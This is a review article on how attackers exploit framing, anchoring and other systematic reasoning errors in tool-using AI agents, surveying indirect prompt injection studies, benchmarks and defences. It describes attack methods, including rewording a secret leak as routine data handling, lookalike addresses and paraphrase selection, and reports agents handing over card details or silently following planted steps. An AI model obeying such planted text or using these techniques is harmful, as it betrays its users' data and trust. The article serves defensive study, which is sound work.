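# How attackers exploit predictable reasoning errors in AI agents, and which defences work

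## Tool-using agents, indirect prompt injection and systematic reasoning errors

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, which produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies to a person, a tool-using agent chooses an action, such as a search, an email or a command, reads the result, and then chooses another action until the task is done. People use such agents to shop, answer mail, write software and keep calendars, and the agents read a lot of text written by strangers as they work.

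An attacker may write an instruction into a web page or message, which the agent then carries out. Another may give no instruction and instead slant a description so that the agent misjudges the matter its user asked about. Slanting works best against systematic errors, which go in the same direction whenever the same kind of cue is present. A random error is much less useful to an attacker because nobody can predict when it will happen or in which direction.

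### One turn of the loop

When a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting with a supplier, the software around the model, called a harness, assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the work so far. The model continues this text with either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request for an action such as reading Tuesday's calendar. The harness, not the model, executes the call. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes how the result then enters the next context window (the text the model works from) as an observation, and the next turn begins. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) introduces Codex CLI, OpenAI's software agent, which runs on the user's own machine and works in this way. InfoQ's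 *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) treats the loop as common to all AI agents.

By the second or third turn, an agent's input can contain both the user's instructions and text written by strangers, such as a product review, which creates a security problem. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on replicas of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. At every step, the agent receives the user's task, the chat history, the addresses of the open pages and the current state of the site, which may include text from an attacker.

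Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-built database program sends its commands through one channel and a customer's surname through another, so a surname that looks like a command is not executed. Language models have no equivalent. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk on this problem by the security researcher Ariel Fogel. He said that a model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and that no reliable mechanism enforces a privilege boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's query and the content that the agent retrieves. Developers can label these parts, but the labels belong to the same sequence, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

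### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, and that text changes what the agent does. Earlier work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user, typing something that made a chatbot abandon its rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of the indirect threat. The attacker doesn't have to interact with the victim's system directly and only needs to leave text where the system will probably look.

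Greshake and colleagues described several ways to get malicious instructions into an agent's input. An attacker can publish them on a page that a search will return, or email them to an assistant that reads the inbox. The text can be invisible to human visitors, and users can deliver it themselves by copying a passage from a hostile site. The researchers demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They also argued that processing untrusted text with a model is close to running untrusted code. The systems they attacked are long out of date, but that comparison remains more relevant, and in June 2026 Fogel still called the problem unsolved.

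Web pages and emails are the most obvious places to plant malicious instructions for an agent, but there are others. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists three places where an outsider can insert material: the agent's environment, its memory and databases, and the outside tools whose output it accepts. Memory deserves particular attention because text inserted there can affect tasks that begin long after the attack.

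### Framing, anchoring and the pull toward common cases

The vocabulary for systematic tendencies comes largely from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied how people estimate and choose when they are unsure.

A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by how something is described, not by a change in the thing itself. Shoppers who would hesitate over mince labelled "20% fat" may buy the same mince labelled "80% lean". In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group was given the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for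 certain, or there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, and only 22% chose the certain option.

Their explanation is that the wording determines whether people compare gains or losses, and that neither feels proportional to the number of lives. Saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

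*Anchoring* is the influence of an early piece of information on later judgements, even when later evidence should outweigh it. A house buyer who has seen a high asking price tends to offer more than one who has not. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 on the wheel and 45% in the group that got a 65. The subjects had seen the number come from a wheel, so an anchor apparently does not have to be credible to affect judgement. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

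The *pull toward common cases* means treating an unusual case as the familiar one it resembles, as when a pharmacist misreads a rare drug's name as that of an everyday drug with nearly the same spelling. It doesn't match any single heuristic in the 1974 paper, but it loosely resembles two. Under *representativeness*, people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a type. When told that Steve is shy and tidy, they think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, although there are far more farmers. Under *availability*, people judge by how easily examples come to mind. After hearing a list of names in which the women were more famous than the men, subjects wrongly thought the list had more women. The pull toward common cases combines the resemblance in representativeness with the familiarity in availability. However, it can lead to the opposite of the error about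 Steve, where resemblance led people to choose the rarer occupation.

When applied to language models, these terms all describe behaviour, not its cause. A model is called anchored if its answers move toward an early number or claim, whatever the reason. Tversky and Kahneman traced framing to the way people value outcomes. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, offers a statistical explanation for models, in which slanted wording changes the distribution of language in the context and the output tends to reflect it. Both explanations predict that wording will shift answers, so observing the shift does not show that people and models share a cause, or that a remedy that helps people will help a model.

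The 2026 paper also uses "anchoring" more loosely than the psychologists did. One of its examples is the finding that models use information better when it is at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle. In that example, position affects whether a model uses a fact at all, whereas anchoring in the stricter sense requires an early item to pull a later judgement toward itself.

### Two routes to harm

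Text planted by an attacker can do damage as an instruction or as evidence. When it works as an instruction, the agent obeys it and departs from its user's task. Li and colleagues showed this with an early 2025 version of Anthropic's Computer Use agent. They used a Reddit post to direct the agent to a site they had built, where they had planted a request for personal details. The agent gave up credit card numbers and addresses in all 10 trials.

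On the judgement route, the agent stays on task but gets the answer wrong. For example, a user asks which of two accounting packages to buy, and one vendor's page makes false or slanted claims, as an advertisement might. The agent then recommends that package or buys it. A filter that looks for commands will miss this kind of attack, called attack by content, because the page contains no commands.

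As a rough test, an attack exploits an agent's judgement rather than relying on injected commands if it would still work on an agent that ignored every command in the material it reads. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests AI agents on security tasks, contains traps of both kinds. Some try to replace the agent's goal with a decoy. Others fabricate evidence or push the agent toward a false hypothesis, and a false confirmation can lead it to submit a wrong result even though it follows the correct procedure.

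Real attacks often mix the two. When Li and colleagues gave the agent the address of their malicious site directly, rather than through a Reddit post, the attack failed in all 10 trials. They attribute the difference to the agent's implicit trust in established platforms. If they are right, the instruction succeeded because of how the agent judged its source.

Rashidi tested framing in the strict sense, varying only the wording around a fixed malicious action and target. Against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that has since been superseded, a plain request succeeded in 25% of trials, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. These figures are rough because each wording was tested on only 20 scenarios. The study compared each wording only with one that claimed authority, and found no statistically significant differences. Comparing the plain request (5 successes in 20)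 directly with the role assignment (15 in 20) would have shown a clearly significant difference.

### What makes a tendency exploitable

Many systematic errors pose no security risk. An attacker can exploit one only if it consistently skews the agent's judgement in one direction, the attacker can write text that triggers it, and the resulting judgement leads to an action.

If a cue didn't push the agent's errors in a consistent direction, adding it would help the attacker as often as it hurt. Anchoring is useful to attackers because the agent's estimate moves toward the anchor, so whoever writes the anchor chooses the direction of the error. Attackers can also exploit random errors by trying many times, but each failure wastes effort and risks discovery.

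Attackers need a trigger they can plant, so they cannot use cues that only the developer controls. This excludes few cues on the open web. *It's a TRAP!* uses six sites chosen because users can write in many places on them, including reviews, comments, posts and profile texts. For an attack to work, the agent must also reach the planted text before it finishes its task.

A model's mistake causes damage when it leads to an action. A summarising tool that misreads a fraudulent invoice produces a bad summary, which its user may notice, but an agent with access to the company's bank account may pay the invoice. Poireault reports Fogel making the same point about injections, which used to produce bad answers and can now set off a chain of real-world steps. Defenders can reduce this risk without improving the model's judgement by using an action constraint, a rule enforced outside the model that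 limits which actions can happen.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an agent's vulnerability by its *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Rashidi counts a success only when the attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in an action the agent attempts, not merely in its written reply. A looser criterion gives a higher rate. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents that Franklin and colleagues cite, simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the attacker's whole plan succeeded in substantially fewer.

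A low attack success rate can likewise mean that the agent resisted the planted instruction or that it never reached it. Rashidi placed the same kind of instruction in the first, second or a later tool result. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials at the first result (with 20 trials, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%), 20% at the second and 10% at the third. The rate fell mostly because runs ended before the agent reached the planted text, as 13 of 20 did at the second result. Among the runs that did reach it, the attack worked in 12 of 18 at the first result and 4 of 7 at the second, a small decline. The attack never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, partly because the model resisted the instruction and partly because it called fewer tools and so encountered less of the planted text.

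For attacks on judgement, a success rate means little without a baseline. An agent choosing between two products may pick the attacker's half the time even without planted text, so the attack should be measured by how much the planted text raises that share. By contrast, an agent will almost never email a stranger without planted text, and the rate in Rashidi's control runs was 0%.

### Where these attacks sit among "agent traps"

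Franklin and colleagues proposed a classification of hostile content by the part of the agent's operation that it targets.

| Class | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Content Injection | Perception | Hides commands in material that machines parse and people do not see |
| Semantic Manipulation | Reasoning | Skews the information from which the agent draws conclusions |
| Cognitive State | Memory and learning | Corrupts stored knowledge or the examples an agent learns from |
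| Behavioural Control | Action | Uses explicit commands to redirect the agent |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Sets off harmful joint behaviour |
| Human-in-the-Loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent to mislead the person who supervises it |

Framing and anchoring fall under Semantic Manipulation, which the paper defines as corrupting reasoning "without issuing overt commands". The tendency to favour common cases has no separate heading, though it plainly concerns reasoning. Indirect prompt injection falls under several classes, mainly Content Injection and Behavioural Control. The paper acknowledges that the classes overlap. Semantic Manipulation, for example, includes malicious instructions presented as a training exercise or a security audit, which combine commands with framing.

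Evidence is uneven across the six types of trap. Matija Franklin, the paper's first author, wrote on X that every type has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. But the paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes a "more theoretical attack surface" and says many categories lack standard benchmarks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has since turned four of the six classes into runnable tests, but its entry for Semantic Manipulation covers only stories about a model's own personality that return to its input, not framing or anchoring.

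## How steady framing, anchoring and familiarity effects are in language models

Several 2026 studies tested how predictable models' reasoning errors are by changing the wording or context of ordinary questions, with no attacker involved. In most models tested, describing outcomes as gains rather than losses shifted answers in a consistent direction, though the size of the shift varied widely. Anchoring results are more mixed, and the studies provide little evidence on whether models favour common cases.

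### The paired design

To isolate a cue, researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the cue. Suppose a model must approve or reject a supplier. One version of the file says that 90% of deliveries arrive on time, and the other says that 10% arrive late. The model approves the supplier in 70 of 100 runs with the first wording and in 45 of 100 with the second. The effect is the probability of a verdict under one cue minus its probability under the opposite cue:

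P(approve | "90% on time") − P(approve | "10% late") = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25

In this example, the wording makes a difference of 25 percentage points. Zero would mean the wording had no average effect, and a negative number would mean the late-delivery wording helped the supplier.

Averaging across suppliers can hide the effect of wording. If a second supplier's approval rate moved 25 points the other way, the average change would be zero even though the wording affected both verdicts. Models also vary in their answers to identical prompts, so the gap between two versions is evidence of a wording effect only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of one version. Rewording both versions shows whether the result depends on one particular sentence.

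A scenario's topic can also distort comparisons between gain and loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, began with four scenarios, two worded as gains (a disease outbreak and a reserve fund) and two as losses (a storm and a wildfire). A model that was more cautious about disease than about storms would have appeared to show a framing effect, so they added a version of each scenario with the same facts in the opposite wording.

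### Gains and losses

Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices between a safe option and a gamble from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six answered without a separate reasoning step. When given no further information, every model chose the safe option more often when the options were worded as gains than when they were worded as losses, as people do in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 in Llama 4 Maverick.

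The models could then read up to four short cards about the options. Two cards narrowed the gap between the two wordings in all six models, but it widened again in two of them as they read more. GPT-4o-mini's gap went from 60 points with no cards to 36 with two and 66 with four, and Qwen3 235B's went from 69 to 2 to 10. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have narrowed the gap only by pushing the models toward the safe option under both wordings. The gap did not reverse in any model.

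*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each scenario stated the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure, and the models answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed in 32.4% of matched comparisons, but it flipped between yes and no in only 0.63%. In about 92% of the changes, the model was more cautious under the failure wording, moving from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no.

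The framing effect held up well under checks. In three of the models, conversational rewording changed the answer in 34.2% of comparisons, while repeating the same prompt changed it in only 7.1%. All seven models rated the proposed action as riskier, on average, under loss wording. The size of the effect was less steady, with GPT-4o-mini changing its answer in 63% of comparisons and Qwen3-VL-235B in 22%. The shift in risk ratings was also about five times as large when the chance of success was 20% as when it was 80%. An attacker who controls such wording could therefore make an agent more or less hesitant, but would rarely turn a firm no into a yes.

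The broadest comparison also produced one of the largest effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a voting problem, 20 times in each of two wordings. Option A is always safe, while anyone who picks option B dies unless at least half of the voters pick it too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording stressed individual survival and in 68.8% when it stressed collective survival, a gap of 64.5 points. The gap ran in the same direction in every family, from 10 points in DeepSeek's models (not statistically significant, p = 0.319) to 100 in Mistral's.

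All of this is based on a single pair of prompts. Only the individual wording states that choosing A guarantees survival, while readers of the other version have to infer it. Part of the gap may therefore come from one version's rules being easier to follow.

### Leading questions and slanted premises

A question can also suggest its own answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built 54,756 questions from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. The right category for one legal case is "courts", but a misleading version of the question asks whether the case is a consumer question. This is framing only in a loose sense, because naming an answer adds a suggestion as well as changing the description.

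Nine open models answered the text questions. On multiple-choice items they scored 55–62% with neutral wording, 70–90% when the wording favoured the right answer, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Mistral 24B and Phi-4 were exceptions, scoring one or two points above their neutral results even when the wording favoured a wrong answer. These averages combine questions that name an answer with neutral questions that come with a slanted premise, and the two had very different effects:

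| Model | Accuracy, question names right answer | Accuracy, question names wrong answer | Gap (points) | Gap from a slanted premise alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 | 5.7 |
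| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 | 6.9 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 | 5.4 |

Within each family, larger models were much less swayed by a named answer. The effect of a slanted premise was small everywhere and had no clear relation to size. The biggest effect in the benchmark comes from the question, which an attacker is less likely to control than the evidence, because the user normally writes the question while outsiders supply the evidence.

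The average direction was steady, but answers to individual cases were not. No model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly, and models answered every multiple-choice version correctly for only 1–35% of cases. Misleading wording repeatedly caused errors on some cases but not on others. Models answered all the misleading multiple-choice versions of a case correctly 35 to 135 times as often as they would have if errors were independent. Each prompt ran only once, with randomness switched off, so the benchmark doesn't measure variation between runs.

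The robotics test most closely resembles an agent's work, and it showed a weak effect. Across 162 simulated household episodes, GPT-4.1 mini completed an average of 55% of the task when the instruction was biased in the right direction and 52% when it was biased in the wrong direction. On tasks with no constraints on place or order, the figures were 62% and 63%. Without confidence intervals, such small differences are hard to tell from noise.

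Merely stating an opinion had little effect on models' answers in *Confirming Our Biases?*, a study by Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026). They collected 14,400 responses on ten topics from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They balanced the design so that a model that ignored the user's belief would agree with it half the time. Agreement ranged from 47% to 57% across models and was significantly above half on only four topics. When the prompt told models to support or challenge the belief, they complied in 59–84% of answers.

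### Earlier scores and labels

Companies use models to grade text, and an earlier grade often remains in the model's input. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score. The researchers drew that score at random, so it carried no information about quality.

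Across 185,271 valid responses, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was present. The eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no detectable change. The average drop was 0.71 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 in GPT-4.1 and 0.03 in Llama 3.3 70B. Scores fell by about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by 0.05 for code review. The size of the drop showed no trend with model size in the Llama family or with the setting that controls randomness.

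It is less clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense. Every note contained a low score, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score would raise ratings. GPT-4.1 gave one creative-writing text nearly the same reduced rating whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it may have been marking down anything labelled a failed attempt. But its rating of a summary rose with the earlier score.

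A second experiment gives better evidence of a pull toward a particular value. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories, with and without a wrong label presented as an earlier verdict. The label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of messages for which it chose that wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%.

Shifts are smaller in broader tests. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled anchoring with three other judgement biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The cues moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. The order of two options had a more visible effect, changing the models' choice in 30–66% of comparisons.

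### Biased messages from a user

A model might pick up a bias from a user's message. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested this with nine biases, eight models and 24,300 prompts. Each model answered with no earlier message, after a neutral message and after a biased one. This separates the effect of the bias from the effect of having any earlier message.

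Compared with no message, a biased message increased measured bias in six models, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o showed no change, and Claude 3.5 Haiku became less biased by 0.06. The increases came mostly from the presence of any message, since even a neutral one raised bias in seven models. Replacing the neutral message with a biased one lowered bias in six models, significantly in five. Bias rose significantly only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

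A message showing a given bias was also no more likely to bring out that bias than any other. Anchoring barely changed in response to the messages. Only the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, rose consistently.

These results are discouraging for an attacker, and the scoring limits them further because Weerasekara and colleagues compared the strength of each bias but not its direction. A stronger bias could therefore mean a stronger push either way.

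The nine biases did not include the pull toward common cases. The closest was availability bias, which biased messages tended to weaken. A direct test would vary only how closely a case resembles a common one, for example by making one small change to a familiar code pattern.

### Newer models and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, show these effects less on gambles with stated payoffs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were largely insensitive to gain or loss wording and to the order of the options. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to both, and wording affected them more than it affected the human participants. In Wang and Zhang's voting problem, the gap was 76 points with thinking off and 25 with it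 on, although they describe this comparison as exploratory.

In Zhang and colleagues' advice study, by contrast, GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, both slightly more than the older GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%). The results probably differ because a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble with stated payoffs and get the same answer under either wording, but no such calculation settles whether to take a risky job. Much of an agent's work, such as deciding whether a seller is trustworthy, is closer to the job decision.

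Elsewhere, reasoning did not reliably protect models. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its ratings by 0.27 when it saw an earlier low score. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse one text step by step increased its drop from 0.43 to 0.63. Adas and colleagues found no systematic difference between medium and high reasoning effort.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic cognitive tests. But those tests are well known, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect unless the prompt named the test, and assigning the model a persona could reverse the effect's direction. The effect was larger on an invented scenario than on the textbook one, which is evidence against the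 model simply recalling the published result. That finding is tentative because it rests on only one scenario of each kind, but it is a reason not to treat a good score on a classic test as proof of resistance on new material.

### Suggested causes

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists three possible sources of these biases. Models may absorb human errors from the text they train on. Their architecture processes each word using only the words before it, which could produce order effects whatever the training text contains. Later training on human ratings may reward answers that share the raters' biases.

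In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, or from instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and answers. They tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, repeating the process with three random seeds. Across 32 biases, the results grouped mainly by pretrained model rather than by instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Random seeds made only a small difference.

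This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than instruction data, at least in small, older models. It is weaker evidence that human text is the reason, because the two pretrained models also differ in architecture and size. Instruction tuning can still make a model more biased. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original tuning, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. A cue that works on one model may therefore fail or backfire on another, though models built on the same pretrained base are more likely to share a weakness.

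Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family with and without mathematical training, which makes the evidence that this training reduces framing effects in gambles fairly strong. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that differences in alignment training explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 reacted differently to biased messages from the other six models. That explanation has much less support, since the models also differ in many other ways.

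## Wording that makes a harmful step look like part of the task

The studies described so far measured how wording changes a model's answers, but wording can also change whether an agent follows an attacker's planted instruction. An agent that ignores a web page's open request for a password may still send the password if the page presents it as a routine technical detail of the job. This is a framing effect because the harm is the same either way. It is a looser one than Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where both descriptions were true, because an attacker's description of the harmful step is usually false.

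### A test with a made-up secret

In *The Framing Gap*, published in August, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured this effect in detail. They asked an agent that held a secret to summarise a web page. Its standing instructions allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted address and told it not to reveal the secret to the user. The attacker controlled only the text of the page and did not know the secret. They counted it as a leak if the agent tried to send the secret to any other address or included it in its reply.

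The secret was a made-up string that unlocked nothing, and the agent's tools only recorded what it tried to do, so no data left the machine. Summarising a page never requires the secret, so any attempt to send it was clearly a failure. For each attack, the researchers ran the agent on a clean page and on a matching poisoned one. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent tried to send the secret on the poisoned page but not on the clean one, which excluded leaks that would have happened without the attack.

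In each trial, the agent chose once between sending data and finishing. This makes leaks easy to count but doesn't show how an agent would behave over the many turns of a real task.

### Plain and reworded attacks

The first set of attacks used ten conventional kinds of injection, including direct orders, hidden text, fake policy notices and urgent appeals. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials. The second set had the same goal but made the leak look like ordinary data handling. Some pages described the secret as a value that a routine request needed, and others gave the attacker's address a name similar to the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of these 160 trials (40%).

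| Model | Conventional attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

Rewording made a large difference in every model except Mistral 7B. The size of the increase was almost unrelated to how well a model resisted the conventional attacks (rank correlation −0.04), although six models are too few to establish a pattern. Their makers have since replaced all six with newer models.

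GPT-4o's 40% is an average over eight pages. Two worked in all 20 trials, three never worked, and the other three worked in 10%, 40% and 70% of trials. One of the three that never worked was a plain version included for comparison, and without it the average is 46%. The figure therefore depends heavily on which pages the researchers wrote. It also varies by chance, since a second run of the same test produced 51 leaks instead of 64.

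### Why rewording works

A reworded page might succeed because it persuades the model to take a step it recognises its confidentiality policy forbids, or because the model never treats the step as disclosing a secret. Rahman and Kim tested this by removing the policy from GPT-4o. If the policy had been preventing leaks, removing it should have produced many more. The conventional attacks still failed every time, and the success rate of the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference no larger than the one between two runs of the same test.

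Some researchers conclude that the model confuses instructions with data. It treats a requirement on the page as part of its task and fulfils it without checking who wrote it.

This particular policy did little in the experiment, but a more broadly worded one stopped the leaks in the researchers' defence tests. The model may also have learned some caution in training. When the researchers took an attack page that had worked and changed only the label attached to the secret, GPT-4o leaked it in 0 of 20 trials under labels that identified it as a credential, and in 10 of 40 under neutral technical labels. Its caution seems to depend more on the page's vocabulary than on the rule in its instructions.

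Models' internal activity provides further evidence that they confuse instructions with data. Developers train models to obey text labelled as the user's and to treat text labelled as tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) tested whether four open models, including gpt-oss-120b, keep track of these labels. They placed the same web text under each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Then they relabelled real user messages as tool output and applied the classifier. It still gave the user label an average probability of 76–88%, and never gave the tool output label more than 20%.

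In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues wrapped one harmful command in 212 templates, many of which made claims about who was speaking, and tested it on an agent 1,000 times. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. This is good evidence that models judge the source of a text partly by how it reads. It supports Rahman and Kim's explanation only indirectly, because their pages imitated technical requirements rather than a user's voice.

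If planted instructions work by passing for legitimate text, adding conspicuous commands should make them less effective. *Decision Hijacking*, a 2026 study of a decision system called Jev, found some support for this. Adding phrases that openly told Jev to disregard its earlier instructions lowered the average probability of the attacker's preferred decision, but most cases barely changed and a small number accounted for much of the fall.

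A similar failure appears in a newer model on longer tasks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software and file-management jobs, with harmful instructions planted in material the agents would read while working. GPT-5 followed them in 26.3% of 1,599 runs. It often treated the planted step as a prerequisite for the job and did it alongside the requested work. Since it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, a user who checked only the result might not have noticed anything wrong.

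The later GPT-5.4 followed the planted instructions in 12.6% of runs. A language model judged the runs for both models, and the improvement may be smaller than its ratings indicate. Automatic checks for concrete damage gave rates of 25.8% for GPT-5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

### The chance that one of several wordings works

An attacker needs only one wording that works. To see how hard it is to find one, Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one of the two pages that had always worked on GPT-4o and ran each paraphrase 10 times. The success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. They calculated that an attacker who picked different paraphrases at random would have a 52% chance of at least one success with one paraphrase, 82% with two and 96% with three.

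These figures are higher than the usual formula for repeated tries would give. If every try had an independent 52% chance of success, each would fail with probability 0.48, and the chance of at least one success would be:

- with two tries, 1 − 0.48² = 0.77
- with three tries, 1 − 0.48³ = 0.89

The difference arises because the attacker is choosing from a small set without repeating a choice. Success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0% for the five paraphrases reproduce all the published figures, so they can be used to follow the calculation. There are ten possible pairs of paraphrases. Seven include one that always works. Two combine the 60% paraphrase with a useless one, and each of these pairs fails 40% of the time. The last pair consists of the two useless paraphrases and always fails. The chance that a random pair fails is therefore:

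(0.4 + 0.4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.18

There are also ten possible sets of three. Only one of them lacks a paraphrase that always works, and that set fails 40% of the time, so the overall chance of failure is 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04. Any set of four always succeeds. Each time the attacker tries a useless paraphrase, the remaining ones are more likely to work, so the odds improve faster than they would with independent tries.

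The 96% therefore applies to a set of five in which two paraphrases always work. An attacker who wrote a new paraphrase for every attempt, with the same mix of good and bad ones, would be back at 77% and 89%. Paraphrasing also did much worse on the other page that had always worked. Its five paraphrases averaged 14% and the best reached 70%, so the other four scored zero. An attacker who tried three of those five at random would succeed only 42% of the time.

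Changing the wording helps an attacker much more than repeating it. At the five rates above, trying three different paraphrases would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 59% for trying one randomly chosen paraphrase three times.

### What benchmarks with fixed wording miss

For the same reason, testing one wording of an attack 100 times measures that wording's success rate precisely but gives little information about other wordings an attacker might try. A benchmark that uses one wording for each attack can therefore record a 0% success rate against a model that is still easy to attack, as GPT-4o was.

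*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference on newer models, using seven web agents and 1,024 tasks. The original wordings succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks across the agents. The researchers then simulated an adaptive attacker by allowing up to 64 attempts per task and revising the wording between attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 78.81–95.41% against the other five.

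Testing with fixed wordings also put the two strongest agents in the wrong order. Those attacks succeeded 0.49% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5, but the adaptive attacker succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5. Nobody could have predicted the adaptive attacker's success rates from the fixed-wording rates. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent tries would have been about 27% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Sonnet 5, nearly the reverse of the adaptive attacker's results.

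The attacks harmed the user's accounts or data less often than these totals suggest. When the attacker's goal required the agent to change something in an application, not just give a particular answer, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.90% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5.

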